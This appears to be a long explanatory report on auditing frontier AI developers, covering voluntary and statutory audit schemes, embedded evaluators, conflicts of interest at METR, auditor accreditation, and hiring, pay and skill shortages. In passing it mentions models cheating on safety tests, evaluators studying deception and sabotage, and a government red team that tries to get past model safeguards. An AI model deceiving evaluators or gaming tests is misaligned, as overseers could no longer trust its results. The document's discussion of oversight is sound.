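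The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes this as continued self-regulation.

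The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has said it will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
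| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

The auditor therefore has to be in place up to a month before the standards are. A good auditor could use that time to tell the company that its draft standards are too vague to check. But the company writes the standards, and the auditor's report has no deadline.

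### Kept promises and adequate ones

An auditor can ask whether a company did what it said it would do, or whether what it said was good enough. The schemes differ in how far they go beyond the first question:

| Scheme | Compulsory? | What the auditor judges |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, in force | Compliance, including whether measures against risk are effective |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and so with the company's own framework |
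| California SB 813 | No | The risks of an AI system, using methods the IVO proposes |
| White House accord | No | Whether the company's own controls work |

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to adding safeguards once a model can answer 60% of a set of questions about biological weapons. Its newest model answers 55%, so the developer adds none. An auditor in Illinois would check whether the developer ran the test properly, recorded the true score and followed its own rule. If it did, it has complied with its framework.

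A biologist might object that the 60% threshold is far too high, or that the questions leave out the laboratory skills that most amateurs lack. Neither objection would show that the company had broken its framework. The Act requires the auditor to recommend improvements in compliance. A bold auditor might add an opinion on the threshold, but the Act doesn't require the report to include one.

Such audits can also penalise the more careful company. A developer that promises to test every model for 30 days before release fails if it stops on day 28, while one that promises "appropriate testing" is much harder to fail. Cotra's complaint that companies don't make claims precise enough to verify is therefore especially relevant in Illinois, where vagueness could make the audit easier to pass.

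There is still a decent case for first checking whether companies keep their promises. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that people disagree about which AI risks matter most and how they might arise. Without an agreed threshold, an auditor's judgment that a framework is inadequate would be a personal opinion, and the developer could find another auditor who disagreed. A finding that the company skipped a promised test is harder to dispute. Because Illinois also makes companies publish their frameworks, outsiders can argue about the thresholds while the auditor checks that the company is following its framework.

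That arrangement leaves out anything the framework doesn't mention. The public can criticise a published threshold, but someone inside the company would have to find an unwritten decision, such as how closely the company watches its own AI agents.

### Amodei proposes embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. METR's team began getting such access the following month.

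The reason for embedding auditors is that the public can't see whether a company is slowing down. A company could delay its next release while speeding up training of the model after it. An auditor who visits once a year and reads a framework would have trouble noticing this, but one with an employee's access could see how much computing power each training run was using.

The heads of several other leading AI companies also called for embedded evaluators. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that said when such arrangements would be credible:

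- The evaluator controls what it writes. No frontier developer owns or governs it, does other significant business with it, or rewards it for particular findings.
- Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise and encourages them to explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak to the company's board without going through managers, and can publish their methods, findings and terms of access.
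- The company can't retaliate for an unflattering report, for instance by suing, and the evaluator has funding that would survive a quarrel.
- Evaluators get the access of senior staff who do comparable risk work, including private conversations with employees.

The letter and Amodei differ on what a company may remove from a report. Anthropic would keep the right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The letter would allow temporary redactions to protect security, privacy, public safety and critical intellectual property, but it doesn't mention legal privilege. That omission could matter after an incident, when a company's lawyers are likely to be handling many of the most revealing documents.

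Some signatories run organisations that could do this work, including Steinhardt of Transluce and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, so they would benefit if companies accepted the terms. Others, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, have less obvious ways to benefit.

### The risk of going native

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, thinks Amodei's plan is "extremely naive". He told Krywko that embedded auditors would get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University who also directs a consultancy, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

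Neither offers evidence from AI companies, where the practice is too new to have produced much. But the worry is reasonable, and most of the letter's conditions don't address it. Rules about ownership, payment and lawsuits protect an evaluator who wants to publish harsh findings, but they do little to stop an evaluator from becoming sympathetic to the engineers working nearby.

Keeping auditors away from the staff would conflict with Chiodo's own advice that auditors need access to people. Having several evaluation organisations, as the letter calls for, should help, because if one group grows too comfortable, another may contradict it. Companies could also change the embedded team regularly, much as US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, but they would have to teach each new team how the company works.

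Some redactions are justified, because an auditor who published a method for making a pathogen, or the location of a hole in the company's security, would do obvious harm. Chiodo therefore goes too far in saying that a company reserving the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards makes the stronger point that deciding what to redact will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The company has an interest in calling an embarrassing detail proprietary, so someone else should settle disputes about redactions. Neither Amodei's proposal, as Krywko reports it, nor the letter specifies who would do this.

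### The criticism of METR

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluation groups are too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR.

One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Critics have also pointed to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI risk.

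METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished. Others in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small community, and that people who have worked at the companies are well placed to evaluate their models.

The reply answers the most serious version of the charge, that an investigator's husband sat on the board while she examined the company. It doesn't remove the appearance of closeness, and METR did use OpenAI's models for free. A simple remedy would be for every evaluator to publish its staff's family, financial and employment ties to developers, and to keep people with close ties off the relevant audit. The field is so small that a strict version of this rule could leave some audits without the people best qualified to do them.

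The complaints about companies and about effective altruism also concern opposite biases. An evaluator with friends at OpenAI might go easy on it, while one who believes that AI could destroy humanity might see danger in an ambiguous result. A developer or an official who wants lenient audits has a reason to complain about effective altruism, and an activist has a reason to complain about ties to companies. Evaluators can partly protect readers against both biases by publishing enough evidence for someone with different views to check.

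### Accountants, non-profits and governments

Accounting and certification firms have the most experience giving formal opinions that outsiders rely on. They already have rules on conflicts of interest, and they can staff large jobs, as the European platform audits show. California's AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions.

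The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that traditional auditors may lack the expertise in AI safety that Illinois demands, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the required independence. It advises developers to start looking for auditors now. The firm sells legal advice to companies facing these rules, but its warning is plausible, because checking that managers approved a safety test takes different skills from noticing that the model cheated on it.

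Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord has a large gap because it doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Firms like hers would benefit if the government required accreditation, but she is right about the gap. She also accepts that good audits need technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals.

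The US accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, have announced a joint product that combines a standard report on a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. This seems sensible for a business buying a customer-service agent, but quarterly tests may be too infrequent for a frontier developer, whose systems change faster.

Consultancies want a share of the work too. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing tests measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes software with security holes.

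Non-profit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have the technical expertise that accountants most lack. They study deception, sabotage and how models react to being tested, and their staff can spot something odd in a model's reasoning. But they are small and depend on developers for access. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because the work of any unmatched role would otherwise go unchecked. Few non-profits could supply enough experts to audit a whole company this way.

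Governments don't sell audits, and they could compel access by law. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can build technical skill. The main threat to a public tester's independence is political. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked officials at the US government's AI testing centre, a supposedly independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. An administration whose policy relies on a voluntary accord may not welcome a finding that a signatory's model is dangerous.

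None of these three groups could do a full frontier audit well alone, so a mixed team makes more sense. An accounting or certification firm could check records and controls, a specialist evaluator could test the models, and a public body could demand documents the company would otherwise withhold. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Competitors would have the expertise, but they would also have strong incentives to steal secrets or exaggerate faults.

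### Accreditation, assignment and oversight

Reformers propose to fix three weaknesses: anyone can claim to be an auditor, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, and nobody checks the auditor's work afterwards.

Under an accreditation scheme, a recognised body would set minimum qualifications for auditors, test applicants against them and expel those who broke the rules. SB 813 is a step towards this, although developers remain free to hire an auditor without the designation. Standards that are too loose would make poor auditors look qualified, and standards that follow accounting too closely could exclude the people who understand AI models best.

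The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, also addresses the second weakness. It calls on Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client, and a satisfied client usually stays for five years. An auditor who writes a harsh report in the first year risks losing $8 million in fees over the next four. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the findings, but it can't easily stop a company from hiring a different auditor the next year. If a clearinghouse chose the auditor, a harsh report wouldn't put the auditor's next job at risk unless the clearinghouse wanted lenient audits.

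Because participation is optional, a developer that expects a bad report can stay out and hire a friendlier firm. Congress could make participation compulsory, or the government could refuse to buy models from companies that haven't joined. Assigning evaluators also doesn't prevent friendships between them and a developer's staff, and with so few qualified evaluators, the clearinghouse might have to send the same people back to the same company.

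Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that private auditors under government oversight can do part of the agencies' work. But a federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure as the Commerce Department's testers. A president who could choose its leaders might influence which auditor each company got.

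An oversight board would address the third weakness by inspecting the auditors, as the accounting board does and as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which is a different job from checking the quality of audits.

California's register will let anyone report misconduct by an auditor, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But outsiders rarely see enough of an audit to tell that it was done badly, and New York's inspectors found little while they relied on complaints. An oversight board would do better to pick finished audits at random, obtain the unredacted files and repeat part of the work.

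## Who is hiring, for which skills and at what pay

AI ethics work rarely has its own job title. Royle (2026), in *The hottest new job pays over $200k*, cites figures from Ladders, a US careers site for six-figure jobs, where only two of 5,613 postings that asked for AI ethics had the title "AI ethicist". Ladders founder Marc Cenedella says companies hire compliance directors, risk managers and engineers and then add "make sure the AI behaves" to the job description. AI developers also spread the work across many titles, such as safeguards analyst and preparedness researcher.

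### AI developers

In June 2026, Anthropic was hiring an engineer to test an AI agent that searches real conversations with Claude for signs of misuse, such as preparations for a cyberattack. The job posting, *Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals*, lists a salary of $320,000 to $485,000. The engineer would collect test cases, score the agent on them, and automate the tests so they run whenever Anthropic changes the agent or its underlying model. Applicants needed Python, strong data analysis skills, and experience with data pipelines and language models. Anthropic preferred at least six years in software engineering but didn't require it.

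Two of the measures the engineer would use are precision and recall. Precision is another name for the positive predictive value that Northpointe defended in the COMPAS dispute, and recall is 1 minus the false negative rate. Suppose 200 accounts are misusing Claude, and the agent flags 150 accounts, 120 of them correctly:

- Precision: 120 / 150 = 80%
- Recall: 120 / 200 = 60%

Staff can estimate precision by checking the 150 flagged accounts. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on how many guilty accounts the agent missed. That number is 80 in this invented example, but in practice nobody knows it. The engineer therefore has to build test sets with known answers and realistic abuse.

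Some evaluation jobs need much less programming. In March 2026 Anthropic was hiring a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* to run safety tests before each model launch, warn colleagues when a new version had got worse, and work with policy experts on new tests. The job was aimed at people from trust and safety, the teams that enforce a platform's rules, and skill with data tools was a bonus. The salary was $230,000 to $270,000, so even the maximum was below the minimum for the engineering job.

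OpenAI's Preparedness team works on severe risks from the company's models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) estimates base pay at $310,000 to $460,000, plus equity. Another OpenAI job, *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, doesn't require previous experience in safety. That team trains agents to make better decisions and also builds the tests of whether the training worked. This is efficient because the team can use failures found in testing directly in training. But it also means the team is evaluating its own work, so an outside auditor should ask who chose the tests.

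Developers also hire people to deal with auditors. Anthropic has advertised a compliance job that involves planning and leading its dealings with the independent assessors who certify it against security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Developers will probably need more such people once Illinois requires outside audits, and people with auditing experience would be well placed to do the job.

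### Non-profit evaluators and government institutes

METR tests models for several companies and recruits much as they do. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role pays $286,000 to $503,000 to run models on tasks, check the results and explain them to developers, regulators and the public. The job requires strong software engineering, speed, and enough attention to detail to spot bugs in a transcript. Good writing, research judgement and project management are a plus. METR acknowledges in the posting that it can't yet run evaluations as quickly and reliably as a formal role in regulation would require, which helps to explain why it puts engineering first.

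Some of the people METR depends on don't evaluate models. METR (2026) advertised for an engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud infrastructure to keep thousands of test environments running at once, offering $285,548 to $428,581. Familiarity with AI safety was helpful but not required. METR couldn't run its tests without such an engineer, but a count of AI auditors would leave this job out.

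METR's *Careers* describes a hiring process that can include a coding test, take-home work and a trial of about two days in the office. METR pays candidates for the work tests and the trial. These stages let someone without an impressive CV show what they can do, if they get past the first screen.

In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was recruiting for a team that tries to get past the safeguards on frontier models and reports the weaknesses to developers and officials. The institute's *Misuse Red Team* separates research scientists, who choose the questions and design the experiments, from research engineers, who build the systems to run them. For either job, the institute is looking for people who have, for example, done hands-on research with language models, published at leading machine-learning conferences and written clean research code, but it doesn't expect one person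 to have done everything.

The job has five pay levels, from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, only £74,605 is base salary and the rest is a "technical allowance". The institute's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, which comes to about £21,600 a year at that level, compared with about £42,000 if the percentage applied to the full £145,000. *Research Scientist*, a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology posting for the same institute, lists a pension contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the whole £85,000 salary. Applicants comparing two offers therefore need to know which sum the percentage applies to.

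Foreigners can apply for most technical jobs at the AI Security Institute, which sponsors visas. According to the institute's *Careers* page, non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, and some posts need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK. Vacancies open and close quickly, and in late November 2026 the institute had no technical ones.

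### Banks, retailers and other users of AI

Many more employers use AI than build it, and some of them pay well. Walmart advertised for a group director of compliance and ethics for AI governance at up to $416,000, according to Royle. In the first eight and a half months of 2026, Ladders counted 2,529 postings at $100,000 or more that required experience in AI ethics, up 36% from the same period of 2025. Postings from finance and insurance companies rose from 104 to 238, with Moody's, Citi and Deutsche Bank posting the most. Royle doesn't say whether the total number of postings on Ladders also rose, so the site's own growth may explain part of the increase.

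Banks employed people to do similar work before anyone called it AI governance. A Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, led them to have their own staff evaluate the models they rely on, work usually called model risk. Lam and colleagues class these evaluations as self-assessment because the bank's own staff or contractors do them without strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. An applicant who searches a bank's website only for "AI auditor" could easily miss the team that checks its lending models.

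The daily work includes reviewing legal and ethical risks and advising colleagues. People in the more technical jobs monitor systems and test models for bias. These jobs consistently require three years of coding experience and a degree in computer science, data science or AI. For the other jobs, employers accept a degree relevant to their industry and often list law, ethics or public policy.

In the text around the AI ethics requirement, "governance" appeared in 36% of postings and "compliance" in 32%, but "bias" in only 13% and "fairness" in 8%, which may disappoint anyone hoping to specialise in bias. A compliance officer might still test for bias, but these employers seem mainly to want someone to keep them out of trouble with regulators. Cenedella advises applicants to describe their experience in those terms and to give an example, such as noticing that an AI agent was approving refunds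 against company policy and reporting it before it became a serious problem.

### Accounting firms and bias-audit firms

Deloitte, EY, PwC and KPMG are hiring AI audit specialists, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Auditor*, a careers guide. Junior staff at firms like these often have the title "IT auditor", with AI added to their duties. The guide estimates that entry-level jobs pay $70,000 to $95,000 and senior ones $130,000 to $200,000 or more.

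These figures are rough. The guide, which draws partly on a job site's estimates, also gives a median range of $130,000 to $188,000 for AI auditors as a whole, and doesn't explain how that fits with the much lower figure for beginners. It's still reasonable to expect a junior auditor at an accounting firm to earn far less than an experienced engineer at METR, because their work and career histories are very different.

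Specialist bias-audit firms include Holistic AI, BABL AI, DCI Consulting Group and Warden AI. This part of the market probably employs few people, judging by New York, where just 11 auditors produced all the published audits that researchers found. Four of the six people at BABL AI who wrote its audit framework also held university posts, which suggests that even experts needn't do bias auditing full-time.

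A graduate who wants to do bias audits may do better to look for a broader job that includes them, such as responsible AI consulting.

### What 3,654 postings show

The careers charity 80,000 Hours runs a job board for work it considers especially useful to the world. Between March 2023 and March 2026 the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, from 540 organisations. The charity tags each posting with the main skills it calls for, and many have more than one tag. The postings from AI labs (here Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) look quite different from the rest:

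| Skill tag | All 3,654 postings | 645 postings at AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43.0% | 37.1% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14.0% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% |

The labs accounted for about 18% of the postings but 46% of those tagged information security. Among all other employers, about 12% of postings had that tag. Security specialists therefore have far more openings at the labs than the overall figure suggests, though most of them would be defending the company's models and data rather than auditing them.

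Public institutions asked for policy skills in 54.9% of their 386 postings and research skills in 48.2%. More than half of the 386 came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which is unusually technical for a government body. It asked for software engineering in a third of its postings, compared with 11.7% at the other public institutions. Non-profits most often asked for research skills (46.6% of their postings), followed by policy skills (30%).

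The tags are too broad to show how many of the jobs involved auditing. There is no tag for evaluations, and the "research" tag could cover both testing a model for deception and writing a paper on export controls. The board also lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks are valuable, so we can learn little from it about hiring at banks, retailers or accounting firms, and it can't include jobs that employers fill privately.

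The labs' high demand for security skills is probably real, although repeated postings could also distort the shares, especially if labs keep readvertising security jobs they struggle to fill. If a quarter of the labs' 314 security postings were repeats and none of their other postings were, removing the repeats would still leave information security at about 42%.

### The skills for each kind of audit

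A bias auditor mainly needs statistics and enough employment law to know which decisions matter. New York's formula takes an afternoon to learn, but it takes longer to learn to recognize when a pooled ratio hides a bad result for one job, or what to do when a third of applicants haven't stated their race. Auditors usually write their analysis in Python, R or SQL, and free packages such as Microsoft's Fairlearn calculate the common fairness measures. They also need persistence, because the vendor may not want to give them the data.

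A frontier evaluator has to be a good programmer first. Much of the work is setting up tasks for an AI agent, running the agent hundreds of times and finding out why something broke. The score doesn't show why an agent failed a test, so the evaluator has to work it out from the transcript.

An assurance auditor needs to turn a vague standard into criteria that can be checked against evidence. Lam and colleagues want each criterion to be clear enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on whether the company meets it. For example, the auditor can check "Before each release in 2026, someone outside the product team approved the results of the agreed tests" by asking for the approvals and looking at the dates, whereas "The company tests its models thoroughly" is too vague. The rest of the job is sampling records, interviewing staff and checking what they say against documents. The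 auditor may also face legal liability for giving false assurance, so it helps to be careful about what the opinion covers.

All three need to understand error rates, as the Anthropic job shows, and to notice when the data can't support the conclusion. Because their readers can't see the evidence, they also have to say honestly what they didn't test. And they have to report findings that people don't want to hear.

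### Does every developer need a matching auditor?

No one person has all these skills, so auditing takes a team. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, wants that team to include a counterpart for every role on the development team, and told Krywko that a role left out "can't be audited".

The résumé screener illustrates his point. A statistician could calculate its impact ratios correctly and never notice that recruiters contact only the people on the first page of results. A designer would be more likely to ask about that, because designers think about how people use a screen.

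Yet an audit team with the same mix of staff as the developer could miss the same problems. If the company built the screener without an employment lawyer, the audit team wouldn't have one either, and both might fail to ask whether the tool measures anything the job requires. IQT Labs' *Five key lessons for auditing AI* warns of "Model Groupthink", in which people with similar backgrounds value agreement over describing real problems. IQT Labs, which belongs to an investment organisation serving US intelligence agencies, put lawyers and interface designers on its audit teams for this reason.

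In its audit of a system called SkyScan, two team members designed attacks that exploited both the hardware and the software, including one that fed the system false GPS signals. They could do this only because one of them knew a lot about hardware. This supports Chiodo's view that auditors need matching expertise, although it took only one person with the right background, not a full copy of the development team.

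His rule would require an enormous team if applied literally to a frontier developer. The three people who carried out the Hugging Face investigation learned a great deal about the agents' behaviour without matching OpenAI's organisation chart. It would be more practical to start with the claims under audit, identify the people whose decisions those claims depend on, and make sure someone on the team can question each of them properly. The team could then add the experts the developer should have hired but didn't.

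### Three credentials

ISACA, a professional body for people who audit and manage computer systems, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in May 2025. The exam has 90 questions. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 33% of the weight to governance and risk, 46% to AI operations, which includes methods for testing AI, and 21% to auditing tools and techniques. That 21% is about 19 questions, on subjects such as planning, sampling, evidence and reports. Only one of the 23 tasks that ISACA expects candidates to be able to do mentions bias.

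The AAIA exam is open only to people already qualified in a related field. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, anyone with an active CISA, ISACA's older certificate for information systems auditors, can apply. Certified accountants and internal auditors can also apply if they work mainly in IT auditing or advice. The accepted accounting qualifications include several from outside the United States, such as those from Nigeria, Hong Kong, and England and Wales. AAIA holders must keep their original qualification active and do ten hours of AI training a year.

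ISACA's AI audit certificate requires a traditional audit qualification. An IT auditor who has one can study for the exam and sit it without ever having run a language model, but a researcher who has spent five years testing models for deception would have to earn one first. That makes sense if the certificate is meant to add some AI knowledge to existing audit skills, but an employer shouldn't read it as proof that the holder can test a frontier model.

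The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a broader certificate called AI Governance Professional (AIGP). Candidates don't need a degree, another certificate or any experience, according to the *Complete guide to the AI Governance Professional certification* by QA, a training company that teaches the subject. IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) lists compliance staff, lawyers, data scientists, project managers and social scientists among the intended candidates. It says the exam covers what they need to guide the safe and trustworthy use of AI. That is closer to running a governance programme than to auditing one.

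ForHumanity, whose volunteers draft criteria for AI audits, certifies auditors against particular sets of rules, with separate routes for the EU's AI Act, European data protection law and New York's law on hiring tools. The foundation courses are free, but the exams carry a fee. Tech Jack Solutions estimates that certification takes about 22 hours of study and a three-hour exam. That is enough time to learn the New York rules well, but not enough for a newcomer to develop the judgement to deal with missing data or an uncooperative vendor.

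Employers of frontier evaluators show little interest in the three certificates and would rather see research or working code. None of the certificates appears in the two Anthropic evaluation postings, the two METR postings or the AI Security Institute's posting for its red team. In another technical posting, Anthropic tells candidates they need not have "Formal certifications or education credentials", though it still asks for a degree or equivalent experience.

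Traditional audit employers probably care more about certificates. Tech Jack Solutions says that job listings for AI auditors mention CISA far more often than any other certificate. This isn't strong evidence, because the company gives no counts and gets the weights of ISACA's AI exam wrong. The claim is plausible, though, because CISA is a standard qualification for IT auditors at accounting firms.

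Lam and colleagues argue that auditors should have standardised training and accreditation and follow a code of ethics. BABL AI, which sells a course for AI auditors, would benefit from such requirements. Still, Lam and colleagues are right that clients have no easy way to compare auditors now. None of these three certificates could solve that problem alone, because each covers only part of the work.

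### What the pay surveys measure

IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) is the best-known pay survey for this kind of work. More than 1,600 people in over 60 countries responded in March and April 2025. Median pay was $151,800 for people who worked only on AI governance, $123,000 for those who worked only on privacy, and $169,700 for those who did both. In the technology sector, the median salary for technical AI governance jobs was $221,000.

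IAPP surveyed its own community, and at least 77% of respondents held one of its certificates. Many people who test models for a living have had no reason to join a privacy association, so the survey probably misses most of them. It also covers AI governance in general, which could include both a lawyer who writes a company's AI policy and an engineer who tests its chatbot, neither of whom is necessarily an auditor.

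People who do both privacy and AI work earn more, but companies may give the AI work to staff who are already senior and well paid. A privacy officer who takes on AI won't necessarily get a rise of $46,700.

People with the AIGP earn 26% more than people with no certificates, according to IAPP, which sells the AIGP, but the certificate may not be the reason. At most about 370 of the 1,600 respondents had no IAPP certificate, and they may differ from the others in age, seniority or country. Median base pay was $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe. If everyone earned the median for their region, with or without a certificate, holders would still earn 26% more on average if 80% of them worked in North America, compared with 34% of the others, and the rest of both groups worked in Europe. The real split is unlikely to be so extreme, but a smaller regional difference combined with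 differences in seniority could explain much of the gap.

Ladders' figures look higher than IAPP's partly because Ladders is a site for six-figure jobs and leaves out lower-paid ones. It found that 41% of postings for AI governance, risk and ethics advertised a salary range with a top of $200,000 or more. Most new staff will also get less than the top of the advertised range.

Frontier evaluators earn the most in these sources, probably because their employers compete for the same software engineers. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI labs, and its advertised ranges support this. It can't match the equity that Anthropic and OpenAI offer, which could be worth a great deal if those companies keep growing.

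Government pay was the lowest of any sector in the IAPP survey, according to *Public sector faces talent challenge as digital governance salaries surge* (Horton, 2025). At the exchange rate Horton used, the AI Security Institute's top salary of £145,000 is about $185,000, roughly $100,000 below the bottom of METR's range for running evaluations. Living costs and pay levels differ between London and Berkeley, though, and the institute's pension is generous. The institute also offers access to unreleased models and the freedom to publish, which may persuade some researchers to accept less money.

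## Is there a shortage of AI safety and security staff?

METR advertises up to $503,000 a year for people to run its evaluations, and its founder says it still can't find enough of them. Yet many training programmes for AI safety researchers turn away more than 97% of applicants. Employers seem to be short of experienced evaluators, while beginners compete for too few openings. The evidence on security staff is harder to interpret, because most of it comes from surveys that didn't count jobs.

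### What counts as a shortage

In economics, a job market has a shortage when employers want to hire more people at the going wage than are qualified and willing to take the jobs. Suppose the market for AI auditors looked like this:

| Salary | Jobs that employers would pay for | Qualified people who would take them |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 100 | 60 |
| $250,000 | 90 | 70 |
| $300,000 | 80 | 80 |

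At a salary of $200,000, 40 jobs stay empty. Employers who badly need staff then offer more, which draws people from other work and leads some employers to do without. At $300,000 there are as many people as jobs, so the shortage is over, though employers may still complain about the salary.

A shortage can last for years if people take a long time to train or if employers can't raise pay, as is often the case in government. The usual signs are posts that stay empty at the advertised wage, pay that rises faster than in comparable jobs, and hiring that takes longer than it used to.

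None of these signs measures how many auditors there should be. A safety expert might think that 200 are needed to keep the public safe. Employers in this market hire 80 at $300,000, so the expert sees a gap of 120 even though no employer has a vacancy. Training another 120 people would mostly lead to unemployed auditors or lower pay. To close the gap, a government or donor would have to fund more jobs.

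Recruiters sometimes treat both fast and slow hiring as evidence of a shortage. JobsPikr's *Talent Scarcity in 2026* counted 11,300 advertisements for machine-learning engineers in the first quarter of the year, which stayed up for a median of 16 days. It calls this a warning sign because companies must be spending heavily to hire so fast. *How to Recruit AI Talent in 2026*, a guide for employers, warns that companies that post a job and wait take 60 to 90 days to fill it, and attributes the delay to the same scarcity. If both fast and slow hiring count as evidence of a shortage, hiring time can't test whether one exists. The 16-day median suggests that most employers either found someone quickly or gave up, but the advertisements don't show which.

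### Auditors for frontier developers

Irwin (2026) makes the most direct claim of a shortage of auditors in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, published in November by the news site Transformer. Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills to staff independent verification organisations (IVOs) under a demanding law, such as one proposed in Massachusetts that would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months.

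Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that few people can answer the technical questions or the related ones about how a company governs itself. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but didn't think it was insurmountable. Both have reasons to care about recruitment beyond the Massachusetts bill, since Frazier teaches some of the skills IVO staff would need and AVERI wants audits to spread.

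Irwin mostly describes a shortage that a law would create. The Massachusetts bill hadn't passed, the Illinois audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, and California hasn't designated any IVOs. Few IVO jobs exist yet, so the prediction is plausible but can't be checked against vacancies or pay until companies have to hire auditors.

METR offers better evidence of a current shortage. It comes close to the textbook definition because it has money, open posts and high pay but still can't hire enough people. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would like a team many times larger and can raise the money, but that there aren't enough suitable people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff at the time. The roughly $71 million in commitments it later announced would pay that many people $400,000 each for about five years, excluding computing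 costs.

METR is only one employer, though, and it sets its own hiring standards. It could lower them and fill its posts quickly, but that might be a bad idea because a careless evaluator could miss a bug in a transcript that makes a dangerous model look safe.

In October 2026 six of METR's 35 staff, about a sixth, were due to receive employee-like access at Anthropic. If five developers each took three evaluation organisations, in line with the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, and each organisation sent six people, they would need 90 embedded evaluators, more than two and a half times METR's whole staff. Because the numbers are so small, a few hundred more experienced people, who would barely affect ordinary cybersecurity, would make a big difference in this field.

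There is little sign of a similar shortage of bias auditors. New York's law has created only a small market for them, and if employers don't want more audits, the few existing auditors may be enough.

### Many beginners, few supervisors

Most newcomers to AI safety research start with a fellowship, a programme lasting a few months in which an experienced researcher supervises them. Many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants. Even so, a spring 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish a technical fellowship that year. The 80,000 Hours job board carried about 1,200 postings a year in AI safety and security over the three years to March 2026, and not all of those were for researchers or beginners. The comparison is rough, because employers fill some jobs without advertising them and some fellows return to university or do a second fellowship. It still suggests that fellowships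 train people faster than employers create suitable jobs.

Fellowship acceptance rates make the field look more crowded than it is. If 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has 30 places, each accepts 3% of its applicants, but up to 300 people, or 30%, get a place somewhere. Several fellowships have also taken fewer people than they had room for, so their reviewers evidently don't believe they are rejecting hundreds of equally good candidates. The reviewers could be wrong, since a popular programme may receive thousands of applications and have only minutes to read each one.
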